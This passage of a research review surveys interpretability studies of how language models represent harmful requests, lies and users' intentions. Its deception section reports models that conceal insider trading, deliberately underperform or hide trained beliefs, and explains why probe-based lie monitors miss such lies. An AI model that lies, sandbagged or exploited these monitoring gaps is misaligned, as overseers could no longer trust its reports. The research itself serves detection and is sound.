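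*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) helps to explain how post-training can change behaviour so much while adding little to the representation. It describes a three-dimensional subspace for moral judgements that forms during pretraining. Post-training rotates this subspace by about 40 degrees and then leaves it unchanged. As the researchers intervened on more directions in an OLMo model, the effect on its moral judgements kept increasing, but the effect on refusals levelled off after the single direction for harm. Refusal therefore used only a small part of what the model had learned about right and wrong.

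Cao and colleagues offer the most extensive evidence that recognition and refusal can change separately. They studied 138 versions of eight chat models, each trained further on harmless data. Such training can accidentally weaken refusals, and in 84 versions the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The researchers applied probes from the original chat models, unchanged, to every version. The probes' AUC at the end of the request never fell below 0.998, even in a version that answered 92% of harmful requests.

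At the end of the template, the gap between harmful and harmless requests, measured in standard deviations, fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. Some of this change was unrelated to harm, because the separation for a probe of whether a request was long also fell there, to 58% and 72%. But the harm probe's separation followed the change in refusals much more closely. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they can't say whether the change at the end of the template caused the weaker refusals.

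The forecast was therefore right that post-trained models would use the concept of a harmful request, and Zhao and colleagues' test with "Certainly" is the best evidence for it. The forecast that the concept would be much easier to decode after post-training looks wrong on the existing tests, where base models do nearly as well. But most requests in those tests have topics that reveal whether they are harmful, so the tests could still be measuring the first concept. A fairer test would train the same probe on a base model and its chat version, using harmless questions about poison and innocent-sounding requests for a stranger's address. If the probe worked only on the chat version, the forecast would be right. If it worked on both, the distinction must be more useful for predicting pretraining text than assumed in the table.

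## Deception: forecast and evidence

Studies of deception in language models test at least three concepts. The first is a character in a text lying, and the second is a statement being false, whatever the speaker believes. The third, which matters most to developers, is the model itself lying, meaning that its reply contradicts what it would say without pressure.

### A forecast for each concept

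As with harm, the forecast below is original and uses guesses in place of counts, and the studies that test it came out first.

Lies told by characters help predict what follows, such as an accusation or a disproved alibi. In the earlier example, they were worth half a bit in one prediction in 10,000, or 50 bits per million tokens.

Recognising false statements should help too, because falsehoods cluster. An article that calls the moon landing a hoax may go on to claim that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated the benefit for a simplified kind of text. Each example states two facts, which are both correct with probability *ρ* and otherwise both random. A model that can tell which kind of example it is reading saves

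*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits on the second fact, if there are very many possible answers. That is 1 bit when half the examples are correct and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Distinguishing true from false statements may be much less useful for predicting real text. In a collection of news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, annotators marked 2.09% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. On these figures, knowing whether one event is false provides only about 0.0003 bits of information about whether another is, compared with 0.15 bits if the two always matched. The labels also seem to record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a strike did not take place would count as false. The distinction may be more useful for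 predicting forum posts and propaganda than news.

In pretraining, a model gains almost nothing by representing whether it is lying. In post-training, graders reward correct answers, obedience to instructions and staying in character, so the model has reason to represent truth, instructions and personas. Each of these often correlates with honesty or lying, so features for them are the most likely substitutes for a feature that tracks the model's own lies.

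| Per million tokens of pretraining text (guesses) | A character is lying | A statement is false | The model is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the distinction matters | 100 | 1,000 | Almost 0 |
| Loss saved each time | 0.5 bits | 0.05 bits | – |
| Total saved | 50 bits | 50 bits | Almost 0 |
| Already saved by a substitute | 35 bits (words of suspicion) | 30 bits (the style of unreliable sources) | – |
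| Remainder | 15 bits | 20 bits | Almost 0 |
| **Forecast after post-training** | | | |
| Decodable | 85% | 95% | 40% |
| Dedicated | 50% | 65% | 15% |
| Used | 45% | 60% | 10% |

The last column is about a single signal that covers different kinds of lie and differs from all three substitutes. The forecast also gives a 75% chance that a probe trained on one kind of lie will track a substitute rather than deception when the two differ.

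### From true statements to deceptive replies

Probes for truth came first. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth*, first released in 2023, that a linear boundary in a model's activations separates simple true statements from false ones. The statements covered topics such as where cities are and what Spanish words mean.

A small transformer trained by Ravfogel and colleagues suggests how such a boundary could form. Given the statement that the capital of France is Rome, the network adds the memorised answer, Paris, and subtracts the stated one, Rome. The two answers cancel if the statement is true and leave a remainder if it is false. A normalisation step turns this difference into a linear signal and makes the network more confident about the next fact after a true statement. The network memorised the facts within a few training steps but took much longer to separate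 true statements from false ones.

Later researchers wanted to detect deceptive replies, so they changed the labels. Andy Zou and colleagues told a model to state the same facts either honestly or untruthfully, and looked for the direction that separated the two conditions. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a classifier on similar pairs. They tested it on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a reply. After they corrected it, the classifier caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

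The labels in these pairs record which instruction the model received. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the reply misleads anyone.

### Different lies, different probes

In February 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues) reported results from 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

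The researchers then trained probes for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested them on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose probes for the specific deception they fear instead of looking for a universal detector.

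The 0.797 figure is too optimistic, because the researchers used each dataset's labels to pick its probe. When they picked a probe using half of a dataset, it was the best probe on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so some of the advantage is real.

The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on questions where a role put the model under pressure to lie. Reversing the standard probe's scores would have given 0.626. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about software problems in the 737 MAX, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that this probe scores honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

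In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one truth direction covers different subjects. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these subjects worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all of these cases, including the sycophantic lies, did well on each of them.

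Post-training seems to have contributed to the failure on sycophantic lies. Probes trained on the other kinds of falsehood scored 0.74 on these lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. There was also little sign that the models use the general direction. Pushing activations along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction slightly worsened its performance.

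### Lies that training put there

In most of these tests, a prompt gave the model its reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues also studied models that had learned to lie in training, and first tested whether these models believe the opposite of what they say. They found little evidence of this in seven existing model families, so earlier studies may have counted honest mistakes as lies.

They therefore trained 13 new models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each with a belief to hide. Some treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. To check that the models held these beliefs, the researchers discarded replies whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of them. They also tested whether the belief affected new tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's spelling depends on the speaker's gender. The models trained from Qwen 3.6 acted on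 the intended belief in 78% of these cases.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly cleared. Chance is 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

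An AUC of 0.75 means that a lie still scores higher than an honest reply three times in four, so part of the probes' failure comes from a threshold that no longer fits. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt rather than training made the model hide the user's gender, so its later drop is probably due to the training itself. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples where that reasoning revealed the belief.

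Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors were better at identifying prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody has shown the same trend for trained lies.

### How a truth probe can follow the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) proposes that a truth probe can score far below chance on lies even when the model still represents the truth. The proposed cause is *perfect aliasing*, in which two labels agree on every training example. The paper demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

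| Listener | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher with no examples of lies might train a truth probe on the ally cases alone. A probe for the prescribed answer would train on the same activations and labels, so it would end up with the same weights. The training data therefore doesn't determine whether the probe detects truth or the prescribed answer.

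The researcher then tests the probe on rival cases, where the label for truth is the reverse of the label for the prescribed answer. The probe's AUC for truth is close to 1 if its scores follow the secret bit and close to 0 if they follow the prescribed answer. Because the labels are reversed, its AUC for truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer always add up to 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it gave every rival the false answer. At the last layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUC for truth of 0.006 on rival cases. A probe trained on both kinds of case, using activations from the same layer, scored 1.000. The truth had remained decodable all along. The mixed training data rule out the prescribed answer, since it gives the wrong label for every rival. (The second probe also had about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the gain.)

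A probe's good scores on honest cases don't show which label it follows. Jayabahu tested two probes on one version of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on that version and one on another. Both classified every ally case correctly, but on rival cases they scored 0.080 and 0.986. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had found a related ambiguity in 2024. A truth direction learned only from affirmative statements partly captured a feature that reverses under negation, and training on negated statements too separated the two.

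The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a leftover copy of it. In another version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe still scored 1.000, though only in later layers, and the model lied to rivals only some of the time. There is also little evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. Pushing the rewarded Gemma model's activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Training a mixed probe also requires labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

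### Role-play and obedience

Aliasing could explain much of what went wrong with eight earlier probes when they were tested on role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues first compared the probes' scores on honest answers from the ordinary assistant with their scores on false answers from characters such as the flat-earther. A probe could pass this test by recognising the character's prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

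In another test, each reply is either true or obedient, but not both. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the possible replies are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for three of the earlier probes and a new one.

| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
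|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the obedience test. The eighth scored 0.956, but it had ranked the characters' replies almost backwards in the test with different prompts. The new probe's training data include yes-or-no questions where the model is told to give the wrong answer, so the obedient answer is no longer always the true one. This small change to the training data was enough to fix most of the failures.

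The new probe may still not detect lies. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant normally answers wrongly. In the remaining cases, a false answer always contradicts what the model believes, so the labels "false" and "lie" again apply to the same answers. The test therefore can't show whether the probe would separate a lie from an honest mistake.

### Knowing the answer and denying it

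When a model falsely says that it doesn't know something, the lie has two parts. The model has the answer, and it denies having it. Al Zami and colleagues built two kinds of direction that roughly correspond to these parts. Their *knowledge direction* comes from answerable and unanswerable questions, each followed by the same scripted denial, and their *persona direction* comes from deceptive and honest role-play.

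On Llama's identical denials, the knowledge direction had an AUC of 0.793, the best main persona direction 0.721, and random directions up to 0.733. On Mistral, the knowledge direction scored 0.840 and random directions 0.755. A persona direction built from roles that deny or admit ignorance showed why wording is a problem. At a strict threshold, it flagged 88% of Llama's lies about knowledge, but also 95% of its honest denials.

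The persona direction did better on lies in general. Its average AUC over five Llama datasets was 0.899, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions at the same layer. However, it averaged only 0.441 on Qwen. It also may not be specific to deception. When lies about knowledge were excluded, a direction built from flattering and frank roles, none written as deceivers, did slightly better than the persona direction on Llama.

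Adding the knowledge and persona scores together improved the ranking of Llama's identical denials. A monitor could therefore detect some lies by combining a signal that the model has the answer with a signal that it denies having it, even if the model had no dedicated feature for lying. Such a monitor is still far from reliable. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught half of the lies on any model.

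### What features labelled "deception" do

Researchers usually label an SAE feature from the texts that activate it most, so they could label a feature "deception" because it responds to crime novels and reports of fraud, even if it represents only the topic of lying, not the act. Such a feature may not activate when the model makes a false claim about itself, since that claim may not resemble a story about deceit.

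*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such features in a party game where the model secretly leads one side and the other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In SAEs for Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, while a feature for secrecy was reliably active. Steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 deception-related features never stopped the lie, though turning down features about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

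These results are preliminary, with only 2 to 30 games per model. Steering can also fail because the push is the wrong size or because other features carry the same information.

Some of these features do affect answers in other settings. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) also steered Llama 3.3 70B, using a set of features that included one labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", the same label as a feature DeLeeuw and colleagues had tried. Turning such features down made the model more likely to claim conscious experience, and turning them up made it deny this. Nobody knows which claim is true, so this can't show whether the features control honesty. A more relevant result is that steering with the same set also changed the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the set included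 role-play features, so a change of persona could explain the effect.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) report the clearest success in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and instructed it to hide the word. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a block of the network from its input. Turning down ten features related to secrecy and concealment made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden it. Turning them up made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had hidden it.

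That last result doesn't fit a simple secrecy control. The comparison features also came from the researchers' list of deception features, so the study doesn't show how well unrelated features would have worked. A model can also keep a password secret without saying anything false.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools also detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, while early versions of it were misbehaving. Such features could therefore help auditors find suspicious episodes, even if they aren't features for lying.

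An SAE doesn't seem to make lies easier to detect overall. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on Gemma 2 27B's full activations with probes on its SAE features. The SAE probes generally scored the same or slightly lower, although some did better on lies told under pressure about harmful subjects.

### One feature or many

As forecast, false statements were decodable. The prediction that probes would follow substitutes for the intended concept also largely held, since most of the earlier probes failed when truth conflicted with obedience. None of these studies tested whether a model recognises a character's lie in a story it is only reading, although pretraining favours representing such lies over the model's own.

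The failures on the model's own lies have two possible explanations. The model may have no single feature for lying, only features for concepts such as falsehood, secrecy and personas, each of which is active during some lies. Or it may have a lying feature that probing has not found, because in the probes' training data lying coincided with something easier to detect.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give some support to the idea that a probe can miss a signal that is present. They trained a probe on role-play lies from Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to two other kinds of deception. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then restricted the probe to about 15 of the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most. The scores rose to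 about 0.93 and 0.83, even though the weights still came only from role-play, so the original probe had evidently relied on the wrong components.

However, the researchers needed labelled examples of the new deception to find the right components. When a language model chose components based on descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The best components also differed between datasets, and only five appeared in more than one selection. The probe may therefore have missed several signals.

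Ying and colleagues' success with a probe trained on every kind of case doesn't show that the model has a feature shared by all lies either. As in the earlier example of funerals, a linear probe could detect every kind of lie by adding up separate features. One of their datasets also reverses the usual labels because the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies when they defy the user's expectations. A probe that correctly classifies both this dataset and ordinary statements can't be detecting only whether a statement is true.

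A better test is to hold out one kind of lie and train a probe on more and more of the others. If the kinds share a feature, the probe should increasingly rely on it, and its score on the held-out kind should approach that of a probe trained on that kind. If each kind has its own feature, adding other kinds should help little.

Al Zami and colleagues' results on Llama include a small version of this test. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, and probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Excluding the lies about knowledge raises the second average to 0.915, which implies a score near chance on those lies. Some kinds of lie therefore seem to share a signal that is absent from lies about knowledge. But that signal could be a substitute for deception, such as an instruction to deceive.

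A decisive test would need perhaps ten kinds of lie, with honest and dishonest replies in the same words. Telling the truth would follow the instructions in half the cases and break them in the other half, and the cases would include honest mistakes and lies that happen to be true. A probe would be trained on some kinds of lie and tested on the rest. If it scored nearly as well on the unseen kinds as probes trained specifically on them, and removing the direction it found made the model less likely to tell those lies, then the model would have a shared feature for lying that it uses, and the low forecast would be wrong. If the specially trained probes worked but the score on unseen kinds stayed near chance however many other kinds were in the training data, a better dataset would not help, because there would be no unified feature to find.

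## Human intent: forecast and evidence

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and wants, and an assistant needs the same kind of information about the person it is helping. Suppose a novelist gives a chatbot a chapter she is about to send to an agent and asks it to say something nice. In the chapter, a butler looks for a key in the drawer where he left it, unaware that the cook has moved it. To follow the story, the model has to track what the butler believes and wants, and to reply well, it also has to work out whether the novelist wants encouragement or a last check for mistakes. It is a separate question whether she would be glad a week later that the model did not mention a hole in the plot.

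"Human intent" can mean a described person's beliefs and wants, the user's aim, or what the user would approve of on reflection (the user's *considered approval*).

### A forecast for each concept

As with harm and deception, the forecast below is original, uses guesses in place of counts and came after the studies that test it.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model trained to predict text can infer the beliefs and goals of its likely writer, because these influence the words that follow. The same reasoning applies to characters in stories, whose beliefs and desires affect what they do next. A writer's aim is most useful for prediction when someone replies to them, as on a forum, but even there the literal question is usually enough to predict the reply. Assistant training adds many more cases where the literal question isn't enough, because graders prefer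 replies that help with what the user is trying to do.

Considered approval gets much less support from training than immediate approval does. Suppose graders compare 10,000 pairs of replies, and on reflection they would reverse 300 of their choices. A model that predicts immediate approval matches all 10,000 labels, while one that predicts considered approval matches 9,700. Training therefore rewards predicting immediate approval in the 300 cases where the two differ. Pretraining text does provide some evidence of considered approval, because it includes expressions of regret, such as people wishing that a friend had warned them.

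| Per million tokens of pretraining text (guesses) | A described person's beliefs and wants | The user's aim | Considered approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the distinction matters | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Loss saved each time | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Total saved | 200 bits | 40 bits | 1 bit |
| Already saved by a substitute | 150 bits (the facts, and what people usually do) | 30 bits (the literal request) | 0.9 bits (the approval people express) |
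| Remainder | 50 bits | 10 bits | 0.1 bits |
| **Forecast after post-training** | | | |
| Decodable | 95% | 85% | 30% |
| Dedicated | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Used | 75% | 60% | 5% |

For the user's aim, the forecast after pretraining alone is only 55% for decodable.

### Decoding what a character believes

An early test used stories in which a character may or may not notice a change. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, sometimes while Noor is watching. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether it was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no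 better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Simple word counts shouldn't be enough to reach that accuracy, because the right label depends on the combination of what the statement claims and whether Noor saw the swap.

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the heads' activations along a direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Random directions had almost no effect. In DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where the model got both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The shift seems mainly to have made that model give the outdated answer more often, whether or not the character had seen the change.

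### One mechanism for beliefs, photographs and code

A model could answer such questions without any mechanism specific to minds, because a false belief is one kind of outdated record. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) tested whether models do this, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either sees the truck move or has already left. In the matching photograph story, someone photographs the truck before or after the move. The code version uses Python lists instead of a story. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate copy that keeps the old values when the list `a` changes, whereas after `b = a`, `b` changes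 too.

The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts, copied one attention head's output from one prompt into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. In some pairs, the prompts differed only in *divergence*, meaning whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the world. The researchers swapped the locations in these pairs to keep the correct answer the same. In other pairs, only the correct answer differed, and in the rest, both differed.

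The two properties depended on different heads. Changes in divergence depended mostly on heads in layers 29–35 of Qwen's 48 layers, and changes in the answer depended mostly on heads in layers 36–46. When both properties changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler comparisons, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same division into earlier and later heads and the same additive pattern for beliefs. The results for photographs and code come from Qwen.

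The heads that tracked divergence in beliefs were largely the ones that tracked it elsewhere. Across heads, the effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code. To check that the heads carried the same signal, Sahin and colleagues took 22 of the belief heads and pushed their outputs along directions estimated from each kind of prompt. They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. (A shift of 1 logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7.)

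On questions about beliefs, the direction from belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits more than a random direction did, the direction from photographs by 23.2, and the direction from code by 15.6. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The code direction had 23% of the photograph direction's effect on questions about photographs, and the belief direction had 36% of the code direction's effect on code. So the three tasks share a mechanism, but it is probably not identical in all of them.

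A further experiment suggests how the signal produces an answer. Without intervention, the later heads attended mostly to Elm Avenue if Alice had missed the move and to Juniper Lane if she had seen it. This pattern reversed when the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories was added or subtracted just before these heads. The divergence signal therefore seems to indicate that the old value is the one to use, and the later heads retrieve it from the text. However, with only two places to choose from, a general bias towards the older one would produce much the same result.

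### Why an economical code would share the mechanism

Sharing a feature makes sense if capacity is scarce. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that recognising outdated records saves 30 bits per million tokens for beliefs, 15 for copied variables, and 5 for photographs, maps and old letters combined. If a feature has to save 20 bits to justify its capacity, only beliefs would get their own feature. A single "outdated" feature would save up to 50 bits for the same capacity, because it would cover the other cases too. A separate feature for false beliefs would then save only what the shared one misses. The model would still have to distinguish a question about Alice from one about a photograph, but it needs to represent people and photographs anyway.

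This explanation came after the result, and Sahin and colleagues did not measure loss or capacity. The model may instead have learned the mechanism for the most common case and reused it. If scarce capacity is the reason, wider models trained on the same text should separate beliefs from other records more. Dravid and colleagues found a similar effect of size, in that larger networks have more selective neurons.

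This result complicates monitoring a model for "belief". A probe trained to distinguish false-belief from true-belief stories would probably learn the divergence signal. It could then flag an old photograph or a copied list, and miss cases where the model attributes an accurate belief to someone. A developer who wants to detect when the model represents its user as mistaken would also need to identify whose record is out of date. The training data for such a probe should therefore include photographs, code and true beliefs. Similarly, steering with the direction to change how a model treats people's beliefs could also change how it processes programs.

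### Understanding minds and understanding speakers

Earlier in 2026, *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) looked for overlap between theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, those that scored higher on theory of mind also scored higher on pragmatics (correlation 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did.

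In 20 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for units that responded differently to stories about minds and to control stories. When they zeroed these units, up to 1% of all units, accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, by slightly more than when they zeroed an equal number of the least responsive units. Accuracy on the general language tests did not fall reliably, but the drop on pragmatics was not reliably larger than the drop on those tests. They call the evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive.

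According to both studies, simply keeping track of where things are plays a large part in theory of mind performance. When Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed the units in selected models, the models' ability to track objects in a text declined about as much as their theory of mind performance.

The two studies seem to conflict over photographs. One of the February study's main sets of stories used false photographs as a control for false beliefs, so its method favoured units that respond differently to the two. A mechanism that treats beliefs and photographs alike would mostly cancel out of that comparison. The units it found could therefore be a belief-specific part that works alongside the shared divergence heads, a possibility Sahin and colleagues explicitly leave open, or they could respond to something less interesting, such as the presence of people in the story. Zeroing the units and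 asking the model about photographs would help to decide. If its answers about photographs stayed correct while its answers about beliefs got worse, the units would be specific to beliefs.

There is less evidence about wants than about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues did not test desires or intentions. In the February study, zeroing units chosen for their response to speakers' intentions did not have the expected effect. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) found that questions requiring reasoning about characters' goals were the hardest for the models it tested. It used stories generated at random from a specification, so the models could not have seen them in training. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 were always right on a standard false-belief story, but only 75% and 87% right on random stories of the same length.

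The forecast was right that beliefs would be decodable and used. Its 60% chance of a dedicated feature looks too high, because the clearest mechanism found so far represents outdated records in general. The procedure estimated the value of beliefs on their own, so it missed the possibility that a broader feature would cover them. The forecast for wants remains largely untested.

### Probes for who the user is

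Work on how models represent their users began with demographics. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from synthetic conversations. The probes were 94–98% accurate. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier using only short runs of text from the same conversations reached 92–98%. The conversations had been role-played to reveal the attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents these attributes.

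Probes do worse on real conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on messages in which users introduce themselves. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes of this kind on explicit cues. Their F1 scores were 0.98–0.99 on new messages with such cues but 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on a Gemma model predicted users' demographics from existing conversations, with F1 scores mostly below 0.3.

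Holmov and colleagues tried to read what a model infers about the user, correctly or not. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, covering 13 attributes, including whether the user was seeking the truth. They then trained a method to compress each model's activations into 128 numbers, from which a second copy of the model could give the same answers without seeing the conversation. Probes on these numbers scored 0.66–0.68 on natural conversations.

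Editing the summary also changed 78% of Llama's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for edits based on the ordinary activations and 13% for random edits. The edits were not very precise, since they also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Holmov and colleagues report that changing the intent a model attributes to its user changes whether it refuses the same harmful request, which is evidence that the model uses the attributed intent, at least for refusals. However, more than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, so the "intent" the method learned may partly be the alarming wording that misled the malicious-input detectors.

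### Probes for what the user wants

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether models represent the user's aim. It uses pairs of messages from people sharing something they have made. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, such as an announcement that a birdhouse is finished and works, but an earlier sentence shows whether the sender wants recognition or criticism. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each aim, trained a probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. At the best layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was 100% accurate, compared with 48% for a classifier that counted words. Accuracy was also 100% at the best layers of five other models.

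Kwon also tested several simpler explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe detects that the message contains an instruction | Both kinds of message contain one | 90–100% | 69% |
| The probe reads a stated preference | The context only implies the aim (a present for a parent, or an item for a portfolio) | 87–95% | 65% |
| The result is specific to recognition and criticism | The sender wants either support or a solution, again only implied | 71–86% | 57% |

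A probe could also be detecting warmth rather than a wish to be recognised. When Kwon trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones, accuracy was 63% in Llama and 83% in Qwen. Warmth therefore doesn't explain everything, but the signal shifts with context. The word-count baseline is also easy to beat, because each held-out phrasing used new words. A text classifier that links related words such as "blunt" and "harsh" would be a stricter comparison.

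Models that identified the sender's aim did not always reply suitably. Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition, and telling it to consider what the person was looking for made it do this more often. Pushing its activations along a direction for the sender's aim raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%, and none of 48 random directions had as large an effect. Three of the six models had a clear gap between identifying the aim and replying suitably, and the other three already replied suitably in 82–93% of cases.

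The same push also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. Two Qwen models went from giving it about 80% of the time to about 10%. Kwon argues that the direction still represents the aim, because it is nearly at right angles to the direction that best predicts feedback in the replies. The angle doesn't settle this, because two directions at right angles can both control the same behaviour. For support and solutions, the push did no better than pushes in random directions.

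A model also has to represent the task it is carrying out, which is easy to confuse with the user's aim. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write programs by following a list of steps. The researchers could use the output of 122 attention heads to describe the next step correctly over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began it. Copying the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ one made the model carry out the same step there in up to 96% of cases. These heads encode a goal that the model uses, but the prompt states every step. If a user asked for the wrong list to be sorted, the heads would presumably encode the request as written rather than the user's aim.

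A test can separate what users ask for from what they want only if their stated goals are incomplete. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives models planning tasks in which the human has hidden goals. The models can ask questions, such as why the human's plan includes steps that the stated goals don't require. The paper studies the models' answers, but the same tasks could also provide examples for a probe.

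The forecast that the user's aim would be decodable has so far been right for the simple contrasts Kwon tested. The much lower figure for base models looks wrong. A probe could distinguish recognition from criticism with 99% accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B before any post-training, so what a writer wants from a reader must help to predict pretraining text more than assumed in the table. The forecast for whether the model uses the aim is partly right, since the effect depends on the model and on the aim. None of these experiments tests for a dedicated feature.

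### What the user would approve on reflection

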